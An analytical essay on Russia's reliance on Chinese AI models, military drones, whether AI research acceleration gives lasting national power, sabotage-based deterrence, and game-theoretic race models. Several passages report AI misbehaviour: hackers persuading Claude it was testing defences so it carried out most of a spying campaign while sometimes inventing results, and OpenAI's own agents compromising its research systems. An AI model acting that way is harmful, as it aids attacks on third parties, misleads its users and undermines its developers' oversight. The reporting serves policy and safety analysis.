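Customers can also skip Russian models and use Chinese ones directly. Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its business platform in the first half of 2026, while Qwen processed 21% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). If all of Yandex's models on the platform descend from Qwen, models with Chinese origins processed nearly nine tenths of the tokens. Use of Chinese models on the platform has grown more than fivefold in a year.

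Yandex's dependence on Alibaba is limited because Yandex will always have Qwen3-235B. But it could lose access to the next version if Alibaba stopped publishing its models or the Chinese government forbade their publication, and Yandex's models would then fall further behind with every American or Chinese release. Yandex could continue alone, but it would have to pay for the pretraining it had previously skipped.

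Vedyakhin said in 2025 that Russia needed two or three original models, rather than "retrained foreign models", for sensitive public services, but only one Russian model meets that standard.

### What the state does instead

In September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He repeated the claim on 26 November 2026, the day Sberbank launched GigaChat 4. Russia will not lead in AI. In the 2026 speech Putin also set a more modest goal, that nobody abroad should be able to press a button and make everything stop working, according to Infox's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026).

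CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that Russia's national AI strategy, which dates from 2019 and was last revised in 2024, concentrates on putting AI to use, with foreign algorithms and models where necessary, and does not present the country as a competitor in frontier research. By 2030 the state wants 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and wants companies to invest 850 billion roubles a year in AI, up from 123 billion. Putin now proposes a new version of the strategy that runs to 2036 (Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026)).

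Russia aims to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. CSIS does not give the type of arithmetic. About 1,000 H100 chips running at their rated speed would meet the target if it refers to the type used to train AI, but it would take perhaps 15,000 if it refers to the more precise type used in scientific supercomputers. Both numbers are much smaller than the 100,000 chips that a single American licence allowed ByteDance.

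In July 2026 parliament passed a law that defines two kinds of Russian AI. A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company has developed and deployed entirely by itself, with data stored in Russia. A "national" model may include foreign components if they are open-source, so models like Yandex's can qualify. An earlier draft would have required purely domestic development and Russian training data. The state oil company Rosneft objected that this was technically unworkable because Russia had too little compute and Russian-language data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s Sovereign AI Plan and Why It May Not Work*. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law ignores security and would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex.

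Sberbank is also offering to build sovereign models for other governments. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June that such a model would at first be "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek" in some areas but would match the customer's traditional values, as Kohanets reports in *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at “Traditional Values”*. Anyone can download GigaChat, so Sberbank would be selling the work of adapting it, including training it to avoid content the customer's government dislikes.

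The Atlantic Council sees a paradox in Russia selling technological independence that relies on foreign technology. The offer may still appeal to a government that mainly wants to control a model's answers. But if that government could find someone other than Russia to adapt a Chinese open-weight model, it could get the same control and probably a more capable model.

### Military AI without a frontier model

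The war in Ukraine has given Russia more experience using AI in combat than most countries have. CSIS judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon, an attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but no parts that would let an operator control the drone. The drones have flown where jamming blocked radio signals, picked their own targets and flown in groups, apparently recognising one another by painted markings. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, an interested party, though its specialists are unlikely to have missed radio parts if there were any.

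A drone like this does not need a frontier model, because its software only has to recognise a few kinds of object in video. A small model on a cheap processor can do that, whereas GigaChat 4 needs two servers with eight H100s each. A drone that has lost its radio link also could not use a model in a distant data centre.

In drone warfare, practice and quick production matter more than better language models. CSIS describes how Russian volunteers and civilian engineers build new drones in garages, and how the state pays to mass-produce those that work at the front. Private drone schools then teach soldiers to fly them and pass complaints back to the engineers. A country that isn't at war has no equivalent feedback, even if its language models are better.

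The hardware is mostly foreign. CSIS identified 705 parts relevant to AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, in drones recovered from the battlefield. Companies headquartered in the United States supplied more than half of these parts, including 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the parts.

In the Journal's trade data, China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of Russia's imports of GPUs and other advanced parts in 2024, up from 22% in 2021. The CSIS count can differ because customs records show where a shipment came from, while CSIS counted parts by where the manufacturer is based. An American processor that a Hong Kong trader sends to Moscow is therefore Chinese in the Journal's data and American in CSIS's. The two counts also cover different goods. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological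 Dependency* is right about AI models and supply routes, but Russian drones still depend heavily on American electronics.

Export controls have worked much better against H100s than against the small processors used in drones, which are ordinary commercial goods with many civilian uses. An army also needs only one of these processors per drone, while an AI developer needs thousands of large processors in the same building.

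Some military tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or sorting through captured documents, need a more capable model. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models for government and military use. They can also download Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 chips, or about eight servers, for one installation. Even a grey market that brings in only dozens of servers a year could supply that many.

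## Whether a lead of months gives lasting power

Russia is waging war using AI that is far behind the frontier, yet many American officials and researchers think a lead of months over China matters a great deal. scaling01 cares about the gap because "it changes who controls the future".

The view that a lead of months gives lasting power requires four claims to be true: AI will soon speed up AI research, the better AI that results will speed it up again, the leading country will prevent followers from getting its gains, and it will turn those gains into military or economic power before anyone can respond. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, supposing that the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 24% chance (0.7⁴). A government could reasonably prepare for that outcome, but it shouldn't plan as if it were certain.

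### How much AI speeds up AI research

The first link has the best evidence. In mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company published new figures on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

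| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

These figures show that agents are doing more of the work, but not how much faster research is going. If agents finished 46% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). If 30% of the original time was spent waiting for training runs, and agents took over 46% of the remainder, the speedup would fall to about 1.5 times. OpenAI's researchers seem to put the benefit in the same range. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount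 to keep the agents, which would imply a speedup of about 1.7 times if output were proportional to headcount.

The figures are even weaker evidence of compounding. To demonstrate it, OpenAI would have to show that agents helped produce better models, that those models helped more than the previous ones, and that research sped up as a result without extra staff or chips. A success rate that doubles in seven months could reflect compounding or ordinary progress. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that agent use and lines of code rose steeply while experiments per researcher levelled out. A limit on compute would explain this pattern, though agents may also be helping people choose better experiments. In September, OpenAI itself expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and overall progress to rise more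 slowly than its measures of activity.

Anthropic may be further along. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff there for eleven weeks and estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The measured factor is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D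 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's faster progress may also have a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asks why this isn't the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later. If it is, Anthropic's progress has sped up once, and the company should not expect it to happen again. A second doubling in the rate of improvement at either company would be much harder to explain this way.

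*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what happens inside AI companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could do 27-hour tasks with 80% reliability. From OpenAI's internal data, Naam estimates a figure 133 times lower, or about 12 minutes. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and agents that need checking every few minutes cannot run a laboratory alone. But even unreliable agents can save researchers time, so Naam's figures are stronger evidence against full automation soon than against a modest speed-up now.

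### Whether the speed-up compounds

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the case for compounding. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add, given that they partly duplicate one another's work. Once AI does all the research, effort E rises in proportion to the software level A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

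Averaging estimates from three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

That result is fragile. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have needed more chips. And the calculation assumes full automation, which is far from finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

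It also leaves out compute. Using data from four leading AI companies, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its baseline model that research labour can largely substitute for compute. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, a shortage of chips could limit it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of two rates, the growth of effective compute and the decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do. Running many more copies of a model therefore achieves little if they all have to wait for the same human decision.

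### Two countries six months apart

A hypothetical example shows how compounding would affect a national gap. Country A starts with a score of 100, and country B starts with 93, six months behind. In the steady case, both gain seven points every six months. In the accelerating case, a country gains points faster as its score rises. Going from 100 to 107 takes six months, and each later seven-point gain takes three quarters as long as the one before it.

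| Month | A, steady | B, steady | Gap | A, accelerating | B, accelerating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| 6 | 107 | 100 | 7 | 107 | 100 | 7 |
| 12 | 114 | 107 | 7 | 117 | 107 | 10 |
| 18 | 121 | 114 | 7 | 134 | 117 | 17 |
| 21 | 124.5 | 117.5 | 7 | 151 | 124 | 27 |

The score gap stays at seven points if growth is steady, but widens faster and faster if growth accelerates, and by month 21 it equals almost two years of progress at the old rate. If each step instead takes a third longer than the last, the gap shrinks to a little over four points by month 18.

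B is six months behind in every row because it follows the same path as A. Compounding makes a six-month lead a larger advantage, but it doesn't make the lead last longer. To gain lasting power, A would have to use its advantage within those six months or find a way to stop B from following.

The accelerating rule cannot hold for long, because it gives an infinite score at month 24. The gap could close again when A slows near some limit and B gets close to that limit half a year later.

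### Whether the leader can keep its gains

The lag would grow if the leader sped up more than the follower, and the main reason to expect this is the leader's larger supply of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. An AI model doing research uses roughly 500,000 tokens a day, so if models became as good as expert researchers and took no more compute to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. A Chinese developer with an eighth of the compute could run about 2.5 million. Growth rates already differed in July, when scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, counting Claude Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's were gaining 14.

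A leader could also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research. Rivals would then have no outputs to distil.

But followers can automate research too. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run experiments efficiently. Followers can also see which directions worked for the leader and skip many that failed. Automation also makes stealing a model's weights more valuable. Today a thief gets a product, but not the researchers who know how to build the next one. If the model does the research, the thief gains that ability as well, limited by how many copies the thief's chips can run.

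Since 2023, no American lead on Epoch's index has lasted much more than a year before a Chinese model matched it. That record is good evidence of how long leads last while people do most of the research, but weaker evidence of how long they would last if people no longer did.

### Turning capability into power

Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Software can be used at once, without factories, but most other kinds of power take longer to build. Even if an AI system designed a better missile defence in a week, it would still need tests, materials, production lines and construction. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay the effects of even superhuman AI.

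Nuclear weapons make it even harder for the United States to dominate China or Russia. It would have to be confident of finding or stopping nearly all their missiles, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, because even a small failure could cost millions of lives. AI might eventually make such confidence possible, but six months is very little time to build the sensors and interceptors, let alone test them. Except in hacking, this link looks like the weakest of the four.

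### Power through adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, changes the balance of power between countries by spreading through the whole economy, which takes decades. He argues that power goes to the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use, whether or not it invented the technology.

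Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many more mechanics who could build and repair iron machines, though it had no monopoly on scientific talent. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but it did not overtake the United States, although many Americans expected it to. American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained far more people in software.

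Three cases are too few to rule out other causes. The United States also had a huge home market and plentiful resources, and Japan had a financial crash in 1990. Still, the cases are some evidence against the view that leading in the most exciting industry is enough to give a country lasting power.

Slow adoption can easily erase a short lead. Suppose country A gets a new AI capability six months before country B and extends it to another 7% of its economy each year, while B manages 10%. B overtakes A 20 months after A first gets the capability. At the five-year mark, B has reached 45% of its economy and A 35%.

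Chinese policy fits this view fairly well. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who has testified to Congress, says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The "AI Plus" programme promotes these uses, and the latest five-year plan prioritises robots. The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan also points out that this emphasis partly reflects a shortage of chips and capital, so China might push harder to develop the most advanced AI if it had more of both.

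Emphasizing adoption doesn't guarantee success. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China was much worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at producing it. American companies lead in self-driving cars. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models abroad isn't clearly a gain for China either. When Airbnb runs its customer service on Qwen, for example, an American company gets the productivity benefit.

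AI could also be an exception to Ding's pattern. Electricity spread slowly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around it, whereas a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. If agents become able to reorganise a company's software and train its staff, they could do much of the work that the engineers in Ding's account did. For now, the large gap between benchmark scores and results inside OpenAI suggests that even the people who build AI find it hard to put to use.

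### What armed forces need

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same reasoning to armies in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that electricity transformed warfare late and mostly through industry as a whole, so armies with a broad industrial base gained most.

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI project, began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven could handle targeting with about 20 people, compared with about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The gain came after years of exercises in which soldiers and programmers adjusted the system together. It relied mainly on image recognition and well-connected data, so a language model six months newer would have added little.

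The Pentagon has since moved faster with general-purpose models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a combined maximum of about a thousandth of a year's defence budget. That December it launched a service offering Google's Gemini to about three million staff. Most of this use is likely to be office work, and changing how the military fights takes much longer than giving staff a chatbot.

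China's army has worked with models well below the frontier. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a small Llama model from Meta. Reuters later found about a dozen army procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Open-weight models suit an army because it can run them on networks with no outside connection. They also let the Chinese and American armies use models from each other's countries, which makes a national lead less exclusive.

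Neither these uses nor the drones in Ukraine require the best model in the world. Hacking is different because a small improvement can decide whether an attack works. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the strongest closed models finished a simulated attack on a company network six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3 finished it one time in ten. At a 10% success rate, an attacker using K3 would need 22 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with three attempts at a 65% rate. On a defended network, though, 22 attempts would probably raise an alarm.

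The United States' lead in AI did not protect it from the first large AI-run spying campaign. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work after the hackers convinced it that it was testing defences. Claude broke into only a few of the targets and sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check its work. China did not need its own frontier model for the campaign because the hackers could use an American one.

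### Time to fix software

A lead in hacking could also help defenders. When a closed model can find serious flaws in common software, its developer can let defenders use it first. Anthropic did this in April with Mythos Preview, which found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders then have time to fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up and anyone can download the same ability. scaling01's forecast for Moonshot would give them about eight and a half months, but it was for general ability, and hacking skill could arrive earlier or later.

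A lead of months matters for defence. Suppose a fix exists and organisations install it on half of the remaining unpatched machines every two months. After four months a quarter of the machines are still exposed, and after seven months about 9%. The defensive argument is more modest than the one about lasting dominance, and more convincing, because it does not depend on the lead compounding and the benefit remains after the lead has gone, since the fixes stay in place.

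A lead of months helps only the organisations that use it to fix their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Known attacks have mostly relied on familiar failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which owners could have dealt with years ago. Hospitals and factories often have equipment that nobody can update. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

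Defenders need closed models to stay ahead of open-weight ones, whichever country builds them. The grace period would end if any company, American or Chinese, published the weights of a top hacking model. DeepSeek's new policy of testing its models before publishing them could lengthen that period, even if China caught up with the United States.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead might become decisive, rivals have a reason to attack before it does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, base a proposal on this. They expect that a state's bid for sole control of superhuman AI would provoke sabotage from its rivals, and that no state would try because it would know this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after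 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A rival would start by spying on AI projects, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would already behave this way. They want governments to make this pattern more stable by stating clearly what would trigger each step and by putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

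For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the bid in time. Spies and satellites can find a giant new data centre, but an acceleration driven by software could happen in existing buildings. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still could not say whether its progress had sped up 1.3-fold or threefold. Supporters reply that AI companies are not hard to spy on because they have thousands of employees and suppliers, which is probably true of a large project. But a government could see inside a laboratory and still not know how long it could safely wait to act.

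Sabotage also might not achieve enough. OpenAI faced a similar disruption in July, when its own agents compromised its research systems. It shut down a service it needed for training, then paused some training for two weeks. So an intrusion can stop work at a leading company, at least briefly. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips working on OpenAI's top class of model by 59% in a week, but OpenAI used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. A saboteur would have to strike repeatedly, and the company might shift its work to other models. Defenders of the proposal answer that repeated delays would be enough, since a project that keeps failing cannot widen its lead.

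The threat to bomb is the hardest to believe. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, to prevent something that might not happen. American leaders might doubt that China would do it, and carry on. China might also misread an ordinary training run and strike when nobody was seeking dominance. The reply is that states can limit themselves to cyberattacks, which they already carry out without starting wars. This makes the proposal more believable but the deterrent weaker, because a leader who fears losing only a few weeks may decide that dominance is worth the risk.

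Chan and colleagues also recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They list this alongside sharing information about incidents and negotiating agreements that inspectors can verify. Either of those would leave governments guessing less about what their rivals are doing.

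## Whether the competition is a race, and what race models predict

Sabotaging a rival's AI project makes sense only for a government that thinks it is in a race. Many American officials think they are in one. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. But competition isn't always a race, since countries also compete at making cars and growing wheat without anyone expecting one of them to win.

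A competition is a race if all the rivals are trying to reach the same goal, the first to reach it gets a large prize that the others do not, and the rivals believe both of these things. The last condition affects behaviour most, since a government that wrongly believes in a prize will still hurry to get it.

### Testing the conditions

Washington treats AI as "a contest with a single finish line and a single victor", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, but American officials disagree about what the finish line is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to see it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to the Trump White House, has dismissed imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar,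 defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's, which is a matter of market share that a country can gain one year and lose the next.

Contributors to Lawfare, a website on national security law, argue that AI competition has no finish line, because armed forces will keep adding capabilities and rivals quickly copy what they learn. The best candidate for one is probably the point at which AI can do AI research without people. Even that would count only if the leader could stop others from reaching it a few months later, and it is uncertain whether such a lasting advantage exists, as discussed in the previous section.

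A race requires belief in the prize and a rival who is also trying to win. The belief is common in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among many similar statements, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both want democracies to reach AGI before authoritarian states do, but concludes that no race to AGI had yet begun.

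### Does China want general AI?

Kyle Chan, who thinks Beijing is not aiming for AGI, told Congress that China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Chinese policy documents mostly support his view. As Transformer points out, the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". However, the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the promise may be less ambitious than it sounds in English.

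Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute used Alibaba's "roadmap" to superintelligence to argue against an American pause. Transformer replied that Chinese companies spend a fraction of what American ones do. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, for example, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this funding gap doesn't show that Z.ai wants AGI any less.

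Beijing's handling of chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than anyone's statements. It has not pooled the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI the American way would require. It has also left about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong while Chinese companies run short of chips. A government that expected AGI soon, and expected the first country to build it to dominate the rest, would surely have let those chips in. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to free itself from American suppliers later, but that is a plan for a long competition.

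Chan is therefore probably right about the Chinese government today. But the government could change its mind within months, and the companies that would do the work already have the ambition.

Companies fit the definition of racers better than governments do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI that actually exists is between mostly American companies (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)). The historian Niall Ferguson counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On the evidence above, the first is well established and the second is so far mainly an American belief. But the two are hard to separate, because if Moonshot enters the first on its own, Washington will see China gaining in the second.

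### A model of racing

Suppose that a race really is on. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety the competitors would give up to win it. Their model has five rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
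3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The number e measures enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

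Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the second team's average payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can cut its own precautions and win. To make up for being Δ behind, it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so its payoff is about s − Δ.

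Undercutting the leader is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being undercut, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula with little explanation.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 and still win. The second team would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and just under 0.2 by cutting its own safety enough to win, so it has no reason to do so. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's maximum safety level halves to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Doubling the enmity to 1 while keeping the lead at 0.2 would have the same effect.

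The formula gives the highest stable level of safety. If the teams choose at the same time, lower levels can also be stable. In the example, the leader's level could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, provided the second team has cut its own precautions so far that the leader would lose by adding more. At 0.2, the second team could not get ahead even with no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

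| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two at either level of enmity. When everyone's capability is public, this is because extra teams narrow the gap between the top two. The leader's average lead is a third of a point with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is that more teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

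More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. But teams that know everyone's capability are not always less safe than teams that know only their own, as the first two columns show.

### What happens when one company narrows a national gap

Δ is the distance between the two best teams in the world, which may both be in the same country. A Chinese company that climbs from fifth place to third narrows the national gap but does not change Δ, so the model predicts no loss of safety.

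Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced Δ, the leader's capability lead, on at least one index. Its release cut Anthropic's lead in Artificial Analysis's ranking from five points, over OpenAI and Google, to three, over Moonshot. If each point represents the same gain in capability and enmity stays the same, the leader can now maintain 40% less safety without losing its lead, unless that lead is still big enough for full precautions.

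Enmity may change. In the formula, e is the second team's enmity, because that team decides whether to undercut. Moonshot may not mind an Anthropic victory any more than OpenAI would, but the Chinese government might mind it a good deal more and might press Moonshot to hurry. If e rose from 0.5 to 0.75 as the lead shrank from five points to three, the amount of safety the leader could maintain without being undercut would fall to 40% of its original level.

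Nobody can measure Δ or e in the right units, so we can't use the formula to predict real levels of safety. But it does show why a rival's nationality could matter in addition to its test scores.

### Where the model fails

Teams in the model choose once and never learn, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months and adjust to what their rivals do. Safety research also progresses between releases. The model treats each team as a single player with one attitude toward its rivals, but a company that wants customers and a state that wants security may disagree about how much risk to take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents a more recent model with two identical players, acknowledges that the real contest may also involve private companies and smaller states.

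Counting the players is also difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Only a few of those programmes could have built a frontier model, and the rest put no pressure on the leader, so counting all 72 as players would make the model overstate the danger.

The most doubtful assumption is that safety work always slows development. Better precautions might have spared OpenAI the two-week pause in training that followed its agents' break-in in July. Companies also want models that follow instructions reliably, because customers pay for them. A slow safety test just before a release does delay it, but much of what developers call safety work also improves the product.

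### Frustrated followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close contest is always the most dangerous. It can be safer than a lopsided one in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A highly hostile and fairly capable follower may use a version that is still risky. If it catches up, it can be more cautious, which lowers the shared risk.

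An invented example shows why. A follower values victory at 0, defeat at −60 and disaster at −100, and expects to lose if it waits. Gambling gives it a 50% chance of victory, a 30% chance of defeat and a 20% chance of disaster. The average is −38, which is better than −60, so it gambles. If it valued defeat at −20, the gamble would average −26 and it would do better to wait. A weaker follower would also wait, even if it valued defeat at −60, because a 10% chance of victory, a 70% chance of defeat and a 20% chance of disaster average −62.

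China is not a weak follower, so under this model the danger depends mostly on how bad Beijing would consider an American victory. If Beijing would consider it very bad, a Chinese company that closes the gap could make the world safer, which is the opposite of the earlier result. The model also implies that safety research that makes a risky technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, and this can cancel the benefit.

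Experimental evidence on followers is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more money immediately, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

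The experiment did not support the predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just moved safely, an unsafe move by the other roughly doubled the odds that the first would move unsafely next. Players who were behind also took more risks, which is the finding in the paper's title, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't separate the effect of competition on risk-taking from the effect of the extra money.

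### Restraint out of self-interest

Repeated contact can also make rivals more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they keep pace with safety research. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other.

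Two evenly matched firms prefer joint restraint only if the rate of disaster exceeds the extra growth in profits that racing would bring. With profits growing by 40% a year if both raced and by 20% if both kept pace with safety, the rate of disaster would have to exceed roughly 20% a year. This threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits, not other people's losses.

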